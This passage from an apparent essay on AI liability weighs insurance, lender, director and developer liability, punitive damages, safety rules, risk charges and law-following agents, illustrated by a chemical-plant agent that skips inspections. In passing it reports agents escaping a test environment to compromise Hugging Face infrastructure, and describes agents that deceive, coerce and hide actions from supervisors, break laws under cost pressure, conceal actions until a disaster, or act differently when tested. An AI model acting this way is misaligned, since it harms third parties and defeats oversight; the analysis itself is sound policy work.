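| Cloud provider | How much computing the company uses, but usually not why | Computing power | The largest could | Run the agent on its own machines |
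| Auditor or certifier | Whatever records the company must show it | Its approval | Rarely | Hire a more lenient one |
| Insurer | The agent's permissions and logs, if the policy requires access | Cover | Only up to the policy limit | Go without, unless the law requires cover |
| Directors | Almost everything, if they ask | Their consent | No | Appoint more compliant directors |

The developer is the strongest candidate for liability when it runs the model itself, because it can see an instruction to maximise earnings or an order cancelling an inspection, and it can cut off the company's access. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) points out that changing developers can be costly once a company has built a model into its work. This makes a threat to withdraw the model more serious, but it also makes the company slower to abandon a model that has proved dangerous.

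Liability can discourage a developer from looking at what its customers do. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) warned that providers might "play dumb", because under the European rules of the time a provider that found illegal activity had to act on it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks in their own models. He still favours negligence as the main basis for suing them. He would also let a victim's case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety. This would help if an agent broke into a computer system, but might not if it faithfully followed the chemical company's instructions.

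The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would make the companies that build and supply an AI system jointly and severally liable. A victim could collect the full award from any one liable company, which would then have to recover what it could from the others. A rich developer would therefore have to pay a poor partner's share, which gives it a reason to choose its partners carefully.

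Cloud providers control computing power that the developers of large models can't easily obtain elsewhere. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that these providers should keep records and help to verify and enforce customers' compliance with the rules. This role suits the training of a very large model, which takes an enormous amount of computing, better than the daily running of one agent. A production schedule that endangers a town may need no more computing than a safe one, and the provider would have to read confidential data to tell them apart. Ramakrishnan also notes that several leading developers are close partners of cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. A provider that cut off one of its partners could damage its own business.

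An auditor can examine an agent in more detail but depends on the goodwill of the people it examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many experts in advanced AI own shares in the companies they would audit. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. It also predicts that auditors' reputations will keep them honest, since a reputation depends almost entirely on the quality of their assessments. *Intermediaries Revisited* casts doubt on this, citing the failure of credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis and repeated allegations of laxity and collusion against even the most established certifiers.

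Reputation is a particularly weak safeguard against tail risk. An auditor that approved 20 plants as dangerous as the chemical company's would have about an 82% chance of seeing no explosion in ten years, in which case its record would look as good as a strict auditor's. Lawsuits may not correct this. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) describes how the doctrine of *in pari delicto* blocks some claims by companies against the experts they hired, because the company shared in the wrong. Huang recounts a proposal by Coffee to base auditors' penalties on their annual revenue. Such a penalty could outweigh the fees from a lenient audit, but it would cover very little of the damage from a $5 billion explosion.

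Certification works better when someone other than the company using the agent can block uncertified agents. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that platforms must admit certified agents that act inside a user's online accounts, but may refuse uncertified ones. At a chemical plant, the maker of the control equipment could similarly block commands from any agent without a certificate. The company could not avoid this check by changing its cloud provider, although it could still replace the equipment.

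A danger may also go unnoticed because each gatekeeper sees only part of it. The developer may know that the agent can cancel inspections, the insurer that the plant is close to a town, and the bank that the company owns only $50 million. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, calls such gaps a familiar weakness and suggests that gatekeepers on the same transaction share what they know. He also supports a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels that gatekeepers report suspicions to a regulator in return for immunity from some lawsuits. A developer might then report a worrying instruction long before it was sure enough to cut off a paying customer. But Tuch warns that broad immunity would weaken a gatekeeper's reason to keep checking after it reports, while narrow immunity might do little more than add a duty.

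### When a lender has to pay

American courts have already tried to make banks gatekeepers for toxic waste. The Superfund law exempted lenders from clean-up costs if they held property only as security and took no part in management. *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1995) reviews how courts applied this exemption. In *Mirabile*, one bank lost it because it had supervised the borrower more closely than two other lenders had. In *Fleet Factors*, the court thought a lender's "ability to influence" the business could be enough to make it liable. The judge expected banks to respond by insisting that borrowers handle waste properly, but a bank could also decide it was safer to stay out of the borrower's affairs. Later decisions gave lenders more protection.

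Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, found that making the lender liable can cause more accidents even if nobody tries to evade the rule. A liable lender charges more for credit to cover the damages it may have to pay, and the borrower pays that charge in the years without accidents. The borrower then has less to lose in an accident, and so takes less care to prevent one.

In an example with invented numbers, a firm will have $30 million left after repaying its loan if there is no accident. An accident does $100 million of harm, and the victims take the firm's $30 million. Taking care costs the owner $2.5 million worth of effort, which the lender can't see, and cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. The lender charges just enough to break even.

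| Lender's liability | Extra charge if no accident happens | What the owner can lose | Takes care? | Chance of accident | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $30 million | Yes | 10% | $30 million |
| $36 million | $4 million | $26 million | Yes | 10% | $66 million |
| $70 million | $17.5 million | $12.5 million | No | 20% | $100 million |

With $30 million at stake, cutting the chance of an accident by ten percentage points is worth $3 million to the owner, more than the effort costs. If the lender must pay whatever the firm can't, the same care is worth only $1.25 million to the owner. Victims then receive full compensation, but accidents happen twice as often. In this example, the lender could be liable for up to $45 million before the owner stopped taking care. Pitchford concludes that partial lender liability is the most efficient rule, and that requiring owners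 to put a minimum amount of their own money into the firm is equivalent. Partial liability can make the lender contribute more to victims than the minimum investment requirement does.

Boyer and Laffont object that Pitchford treats the owner's wealth as fixed. They argue that if lenders could choose whom to finance, full liability would lead them to choose owners rich enough to pay for an accident, and the conflict between compensation and care would disappear. In a 2001 reply to other critics, Pitchford accepted that deep pockets and a creditor's bargaining power reduce the effect.

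In Boyer and Laffont's model, the best level of lender liability depends on what the lender can observe. If it can see both the firm's profits and its precautions, full liability produces the right amount of care and lending. If it can see the precautions but not the profits, full liability leads it to lend too little, and partial liability is better. *Environmental Risks* finds that liable banks are more willing to refinance a firm that has caused an accident. An owner who expected such help might worry less about having one.

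### If developers charge for the risk

A developer liable for its customers' accidents would also add the expected cost to its price. The problem Pitchford identified with credit could then arise with access to a model, but the developer may be able to observe its customers more closely than a bank can observe its borrowers.

Suppose the developer can check whether the chemical company's agent has permission to cancel inspections. The developer charges nothing extra for an agent without that permission and $4.95 million a year for an agent with it. The company earns $10 million with the restricted agent and about $6 million with the riskier one, so it chooses the restricted agent. The company still has only $50 million to lose, but the developer's fee makes the danger an ordinary expense that the company weighs when choosing an agent.

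If the developer can't check whether the company carries out inspections, it charges every such customer the same amount, and the company has no reason to keep the inspections. The surcharge reduces what the company has to lose from $50 million to about $45 million. This doesn't change its choice, because it would order inspections only if it had at least $1 billion at stake.

Pitchford's effect is also small for richer firms facing tail risk. The surcharge would reduce their care only slightly, as an insurance premium does when the insurer can't observe care. The effect is large in the lending example because accidents there are likely. The effect could also matter for an AI service that often causes serious losses, or for a start-up that had to spend most of its money on the surcharge.

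The strongest reason to expect liability to work better on developers than on lenders is that a developer can make its product safer, which a bank can't do with a loan. A rich developer that had to pay for explosions would make the $200,000 change that makes them ten times less likely, even if it knew nothing about what individual customers did.

Liability could also lead rich developers to withdraw from dangerous work and leave it to companies that can't pay damages. The American Oil Pollution Act of 1990 had a similar effect on shipping when it removed most limits on liability for spills. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced they would ship less oil to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers in American trade in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991,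 though much of that rise may have come before the law. An AI developer could withdraw in a similar way by licensing its model to small resellers, which would then run agents for the most dangerous customers.

### Making developers guarantee one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the leading AI developers gatekeepers for one another. If one caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the others would have to cover the rest. The proposal is based on the American state system in which other insurers pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which officials would estimate from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

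In the table's scenario, the developer at fault has $210 billion, like Anthropic, and five others have $300 billion each and split the rest of the loss equally. Friedman uses two of these losses as reference points: the $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and the estimated $16 trillion cost of Covid-19 to the United States.

| Harm | Each of the others owes | Victims recover without the scheme | Victims recover with it |
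|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| $500 billion | $58 billion | 42% | 100% |
| $3.5 trillion | $658 billion | 6% | 49% |
| $16 trillion | $3.2 trillion | 1% | 11% |

The scheme closes the gap for losses between $210 billion and about $1.7 trillion. A larger loss would bankrupt all six developers, and none would then have a financial reason to keep the disaster from growing.

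Even these figures assume that the other five keep their wealth after the disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that the industry already shares a reputation, so an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt every leading developer. It uses this to argue for shared liability, which would strengthen an incentive that developers already have. But a shared reputation also means that the other five would lose customers and investors just when they had to pay.

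The developers could also fail in similar ways at the same time. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks. In the July breach, OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These disclosures make it harder to believe that such failures would be confined to one careless developer while the rest could still pay. The timing doesn't prove a common cause, though, because one disclosure may have prompted the others.

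In Friedman's simplest version, the other developers pay only after the developer at fault has used up its own money. This prevents the developer from relying on its competitors to save it, but doesn't change its own incentive to take care, because it loses $210 billion in a catastrophe with or without the scheme. Any extra care has to come from pressure by the other five.

Developers can free ride on that pressure. Suppose a precaution would cost one developer $300 million and lower the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The developer would save $210 million in expected losses, so it would refuse unless others contributed the remaining $90 million. The other five would save $290 million between them, or $58 million each. Any two of them would gain by splitting the $90 million, but none would pay it alone, and each would prefer to let others contribute. They could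 solve this by forming a mutual with compulsory dues, as Friedman suggests, citing the mutual insurers that many large American law firms have set up.

Sharing safety tools would be easier than policing competitors. Friedman points out that any number of developers can use the same tool, and that competitors can often copy it, so its inventor earns little by selling it. A developer that might have to pay for its rivals' disasters would have a reason to give the tool away.

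Checking on a rival is much harder. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* notes that developers control much of the evidence outsiders need, including training data and logs of tests in which people deliberately attack a model. Competitors would understand this evidence better than most officials, but they are also the companies a developer would least want to show it to. Competitors would also gain from exaggerating the danger, because any delay to a rival's model would bring them more customers.

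The developers might instead collude, by agreeing to release fewer models and charge more for them, or by quietly ignoring one another's bad practices. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, lists restricted output, divided markets and shared information among the antitrust concerns. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful but would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An exemption for safety research and incident reports would carry a modest risk. Exempting an agreement to delay dangerous models is more difficult because such an agreement restricts output by design, yet competition makes each developer reluctant to delay on its own.

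Friedman wants safer developers to pay a smaller share of the bill, but the formula bases shares on computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a developer's size more than its care. A developer that doubled its safety testing would still owe the same share. Including the results of independent tests in the formula would reward care more directly, although developers would then have a reason to choose easy tests.

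Shared liability also requires a court to first find a leading developer liable. If the chemical company's agent worked as designed and only the company was at fault, the guarantee would not apply. When it did apply, though, the guarantee could compensate many more victims of a loss of several hundred billion dollars than one developer could. Whether it would prevent such losses depends on how well the developers could supervise one another.

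### Directors who approve the agent

Directors can refuse to let an agent control the plant. They can't pay for the damage from an explosion, but a personal penalty could still give them a reason to refuse. Suppose a director receives 1% of the chemical company's profits. The director gains $10,000 a year if the plant skips inspections, while the director's expected share of the company's own loss is only $500. A personal penalty of more than $9.5 million after an explosion would make the director insist on inspections. A much smaller penalty would be enough for an outside director on a flat fee, who gains nothing from skipping them. However, outside directors usually know less about how the plant runs.

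A company can undo a penalty on its managers by agreeing to pay it. Kraakman notes that firms with plenty of money protect their managers through insurance or indemnities, so managers' personal liability mainly protects victims of firms without enough assets, where a personal stake matters most. But if the chemical company were a subsidiary, its rich parent could promise to cover the directors' losses while owing the town nothing. The law would have to forbid that promise, as it already forbids such promises for some kinds of misconduct.

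A penalty can deter only directors who could have known about the danger. Blycha and colleagues argue that agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions in published incidents, so a firm that uses agents knows or ought to know that this can happen. It is therefore reasonable to expect directors to limit an agent's powers, but harder to justify blaming them when an agent that passed sensible tests fails in a way nobody had seen before. After a catastrophe, a judge may also underestimate how unlikely it had seemed.

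Strict personal liability would punish directors in both cases. Careful people might then refuse to serve, or reject agents that were worth using. Kraakman describes a similar argument by Chapman, who thinks corporate liability has the advantage of not making managers too cautious in order to protect themselves.

A duty to make proper enquiries would be fairer. An existing rule protects directors from liability for informed decisions made in good faith. Under a proposal by Maria Lucia Passador and Maria Lillà Montagnani of Bocconi University in Milan, reported by Board Agenda, directors who relied on AI would keep this protection only if they had engaged critically with the system and documented why they relied on it. They would need to know what to ask, but not how to program. At the chemical plant, directors could check before any accident whether the agent can cancel inspections and whether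 it counts harm to the town.

Passador and Montagnani focus mainly on AI that advises the board and whether it serves the company. Like the duties Rhee proposes for AI managers, this duty would protect the town only if it covered harm to outsiders. It would also have to require more than paperwork. Huang reports Partnoy's complaint that gatekeepers spend too much on meeting the formal requirements of a due diligence defence, and boards could easily do the same with AI.

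Making directors liable only when they approve AI could increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a human operator has a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and a well-tested agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance. A director who would be punished for a disaster caused by the agent but not one caused by the operator has a personal reason to keep the operator. Holding directors to the same duty whichever they choose would remove that reason.

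## Remedies that do not depend on paying for the catastrophe

Insurance, asset requirements and liability for shareholders, lenders or rival developers are all ways to make more money available to pay for a disaster, but that money is always limited. Even if six of the richest AI developers guaranteed one another's liabilities, victims of a $16 trillion loss would recover about a tenth of it. A catastrophe could also leave no courts to hear a claim, or no survivors to bring one. Trout considers it obvious that no commercial insurer can cover a threat to human existence.

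Stricter liability doesn't remove this limit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill, would make developers strictly liable only after a catastrophe, such as one that kills at least 100 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property within a year. It does not require them to carry insurance that could pay for the catastrophe.

### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

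*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that when an accident shows that a much larger one was possible, courts should make the company pay for the larger risk as well as the harm it caused. In Weil's example, an AI agent running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers for a risky drug, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using this agent carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of their compensation. The company thus pays for the risk before a catastrophe happens, while it still has money and the courts still work.

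Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that each victim should receive:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the victim's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only a tenth. EA is the average of EP across all compensable injuries, so victims whose injuries are more closely tied to the catastrophe receive more.

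Suppose that skipping inspections at the chemical company with $50 million also creates a 10% chance each year of a gas leak that does $500,000 of harm. The expected harm from leaks is then $50,000 a year. An explosion has a one-in-a-thousand chance and would cause $4.95 billion of damage beyond what the company could pay, so N is $4.95 million. After a leak, the victims receive $500,000 in compensation, which is ten times the expected harm from leaks, so the punitive award is ten times N, or $49.5 million. Together, the compensation and the award take all of the company's $50 million.

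The award has to be ten times N because a leak happens only one year in ten. Weil's clinical trial example leaves out this adjustment. Its $2 billion award would be right only if the agent was certain to cause a smaller accident. If the chance was 10%, the award should be $20 billion. Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has done, which has the same effect. The table shows how much this matters to the chemical company, which saves $1 million a year by skipping inspections.

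| Chance of a leak each year | Punitive award after a leak | Company's expected payments a year, including for an explosion | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $49.5 million | $5.05 million | Kept |
| 10%, with no adjustment for rarity | $4.95 million | $595,000 | Skipped |
| 1% | $495 million, mostly unpaid | $550,000 | Skipped |

In the last row, the company cannot pay the full punitive award. It could do so only if leaks were at least 100 times as likely as explosions, because the unpaid harm from an explosion is about 100 times what the company owns. A developer with $210 billion facing a $3.5 trillion catastrophe could pay in full only if smaller accidents were at least about 16 times as likely as the catastrophe.

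### Whether courts could make it work

A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests testing whether the AI model could follow each known path to catastrophe, and whether it would if it could. The jury would then have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the company released the model.

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil argues that juries can be inaccurate so long as they don't lean in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. This holds for a company that can pay any award, but the chemical company has only $50 million. If juries were equally likely to set its award at half or one and a half times the right amount, it would pay about $25 million for the low award and all $50 million for the high one. Random errors alone would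 therefore cut its expected payment by a quarter, to about $38 million.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that companies would learn much from such unpredictable awards, and thinks they might see lawyers as a safer investment than precautions. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a fixed formula instead, in which damages would rise with the number of dangerous features on a checklist that an accident displayed. This would limit juries' discretion, but Weil objects that many of the items are matters of degree and that the formula tracks the actual risk only loosely.

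A company might also prevent the smaller accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts that this could happen in a comment on his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024). His formula partly corrects for it. If the chemical company bought a detector that halved the chance of a leak but did nothing about explosions, the award after a leak would double and the expected punitive payment would stay the same. But the company can't pay double, so its expected payments for leaks would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million. Once leaks were rarer than about 2% a year, it would gain by skipping inspections again. It would have the same incentive to hide leaks or settle quietly with the victims.

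The smaller accident may also never happen, especially if an agent is capable enough to conceal its actions until it can cause a disaster. Weil replies that the method can work without such an accident, because companies will take care if they think one is likely. He concedes that it fails if they are confident that none will happen. The cybersecurity incidents involving Claude Mythos 5 suggest that current models do cause smaller accidents that serve as warnings, although a jury would have struggled to say how much worse those incidents could have been.

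American law is a further obstacle, because courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. Weil thinks judges are unlikely to change this and looks mainly to legislators. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which he would propose combining punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurance gives a developer some reason to be careful even if it expects no warning, but only up to the policy limit.

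### Safety rules set in advance

A regulator can require a precaution before any accident happens. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares strict liability with a single safety standard for every firm. Each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how that harm varies across firms. The regulator's best standard is therefore the care that suits the average firm, which is too much for safer firms and too little for more dangerous ones. Under liability, each firm can adjust its care to its own risk, but it has less reason to take care if its assets couldn't cover the harm or if it might not be sued.

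Suppose that in the $100 billion illustration half the firms could do $20 billion of harm and half could do $180 billion.

| Rule | Care at safer firms | Care at more dangerous firms | Average care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best care for each firm | $30 million | $52 million | $51 million |
| One standard for all | $46 million | $46 million | $56 million |
| Liability, firms worth $100 billion | $30 million | $46 million | $52 million |
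| Liability, firms worth $10 billion | $23 million | $23 million | $123 million |

The standard fits neither kind of firm exactly, but this costs only $5 million. Liability does better than the standard if each firm owns more than about $57 billion, and much worse if the firms own little. Shavell proved that regulation does better than liability whenever a firm's assets or its chance of being sued is low enough.

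He also found that combining regulation with liability is usually best, because the regulator can set a lower standard and let liability push the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But when firms have very few assets, none of them does more than the standard requires. A regulator dealing with companies like the chemical company therefore can't count on lawsuits to make up for a weak rule.

The expected penalty for breaking a safety rule can be small because it only has to exceed what the firm saves by breaking it. If inspectors catch the chemical company half the time, a fine of slightly more than $2 million will make it keep the inspections, and it can easily afford that. The regulator also doesn't need to know the exact probability of an explosion. Inspections cost $1 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm, so they are worth requiring if skipping them creates more than a one in 5,000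 chance of an explosion.

A regulator does need to know that inspections work. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, that regulators know less than developers, and that rules give companies little reason to look for better precautions. This is a strong argument against relying on rules to govern how developers train new models. It is weaker for a chemical plant, because engineers understand explosions well and a ban on AI agents cancelling inspections would work whatever an agent's reason for wanting to cancel one.

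A regulator may even know more about a shared danger than the firms that face it. Shavell extended the model to cover this case, in which regulation can correct firms' mistakes as well as their incentives. For example, an agency that received reports from every plant could spot a flaw in an AI model that the plants all use, as an insurer with many customers might.

Like negligence liability, safety rules do little to limit how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes, as Shavell pointed out in 1986. A firm that follows the rules may still run a plant that does more harm than good.

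### A charge on the risk itself

The state could instead charge firms each year for the harm they are expected to cause. Shavell (2010) notes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that a firm can often pay such a tax in full even if it could never pay for the harm. A $5 million annual charge for skipping inspections would lead the chemical company to keep them, as would a similar fee charged by a liable developer.

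Like the developer's fee, the charge works only if its amount depends on the precautions taken. In Shavell's example, a tax on the amount of oil a tanker carries gives its owner no reason to train the crew or fit sonar. He suggests taxes suit pollution, where each tonne does similar harm, and liability suits most accidents. But his model leaves out injurers who can't pay, so it doesn't show which is better for catastrophes.

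Weil makes a similar objection to taxing AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but one model may be much more dangerous than another of the same size.

Trout tries to solve this problem with a compulsory fee for each large training run. The government would estimate how much harm various disasters would do and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely each disaster is. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay people more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect most others to be honest, each earns the most by being honest. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when setting its fee. The fees would help fund safety research.

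Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government cover because the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it carefully. The fee he proposes could have the same fault. He recommends basing it on computing power, and his sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount. The fee would give developers a reason to take more care only if the survey also covered their precautions.

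### Agents that refuse to break the law

The remaining approach is to regulate the agent's design. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even when the people they work for want them to. The law would place duties directly on the agents. Older proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code, but the paper points out that language models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

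An AI agent built to obey statutes would restore some of the restraint a firm loses when AI replaces a manager who feared prison. If a statute required monthly inspections, the agent would order them whether the company owned $50 million or $10 billion. Without such a statute, the agent could skip them unless its designers also made it obey the general duty to take reasonable care. It would then have to predict what a court would consider reasonable.

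In the toner purchasing experiment, a cost-cutting board policy made several models break a legal rule almost every time. Developers would have to train agents to resist such pressure.

### Agents that count all the harm

A stricter rule would require any agent that makes dangerous decisions to count the full harm to everyone, including harm its firm would never pay for. The chemical company's agent would then keep the inspections.

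The rule would do more in the $100 billion illustration. The firm with $1 billion would spend $46 million on care instead of nothing, reducing the probability of an accident from 1% to 0.01%. The agent would also install the $10 million containment system if it were available, because it would count every dollar of damage the system prevented.

Shareholders would resist the rule because it would cost the chemical company's owners $950,000 a year, and the owners of the $1 billion firm about $36 million. They could comply with it only formally, by giving the agent a low estimate of the danger or by splitting the work so that the agent scheduling production had no information about explosions. They could also hand the decision back to a manager whose bonus depends on profit. To prevent that, the law would have to require the inspections directly or place a similar duty on human managers.

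A regulator could check compliance by putting a copy of the agent, with its instructions, in a simulated plant, a version of the experiment that researchers have yet to run. The agent's choice should not depend on the company's assets, and it should keep the inspections until the chance of an explosion falls to one in 5,000. An agent that counted only the company's $50 million would stop them once the chance fell to one in 50. The regulator could run this test without knowing the true probability of an explosion or how the model works internally.

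The regulator would also have to compare the agent's probability estimates with those of independent engineers to catch an agent that underestimated the probability. The agent might behave differently if it recognised the test. The company could also change the agent's instructions the day after the test, so the regulator would need continuing access to them.

Counting all the harm also requires a price for human life. American agencies use about $10 million per life. Weil notes that court awards tend to be lower, largely because they leave out what a life was worth to the person who lost it, so an agent that counted only legal damages would undercount the harm. At the agencies' figure, the deaths of eight billion people would be an $80,000 trillion loss. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then outweigh any profit below $80 million, and anyone who could persuade the agent that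 such a chance existed could stop the plant. The rule would therefore need a minimum standard of evidence for the dangers an agent has to consider.

### Dangers that nobody has foreseen

To guard against AI that develops in ways its designers never intended, Kovac envisages a specialised agency for superhuman systems, like the American Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. He also discusses a compensation fund that could work like the American vaccine injury programme, which uses a tax on vaccines to pay people harmed by them, without requiring proof of fault.

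A regulator can't require a specific precaution against a danger nobody has imagined. But an agency that can withhold approval can at least make the developer show that a model is safe, and can limit what the model controls until it has a longer record. This would reduce the harm from some surprises but also delay useful systems. Kovac acknowledges that regulators' limited knowledge can make their rules inefficient.

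The fund would help victims of an unforeseen accident who could not show that anyone was at fault. It would not make AI safer if every user paid the same levy, and a large enough catastrophe would exhaust it.

### Who needs to know what

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run. Since nobody can pay for the largest catastrophes, the choice among the remedies in this section depends mainly on who knows more about the risk.

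| Tool | What someone must know | Who must know it |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages after a smaller accident | How likely and how large the catastrophe was, and how likely the smaller accident was | The jury |
| Safety rule | Which precautions work, and roughly whether they are worth the cost | The regulator |
| Charge on risk | How likely and how large the harm is, with and without each precaution | The agency that sets the charge |
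| Law-following agent | What the law requires | The agent, and whoever tests it |
| Agent that counts all the harm | How likely and how large the harm is for each decision | The agent, and whoever checks its estimates |

For the chemical plant, the safety rule requires the least knowledge, since the same inspections are justified whether the explosion risk is one in 1,000 or one in 4,000. A punitive award or a charge would have to be four times as large at the higher risk. An agent that counts all the harm becomes more useful when it makes thousands of different decisions that no regulator could cover with separate rules.

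The developer of a new frontier model usually knows the most about its danger, but has a reason to understate it when paying a charge, defending a lawsuit or seeking a regulator's approval. Trout's survey at least pays respondents for honest answers, though he accepts that the method needs more testing, and nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against experience.
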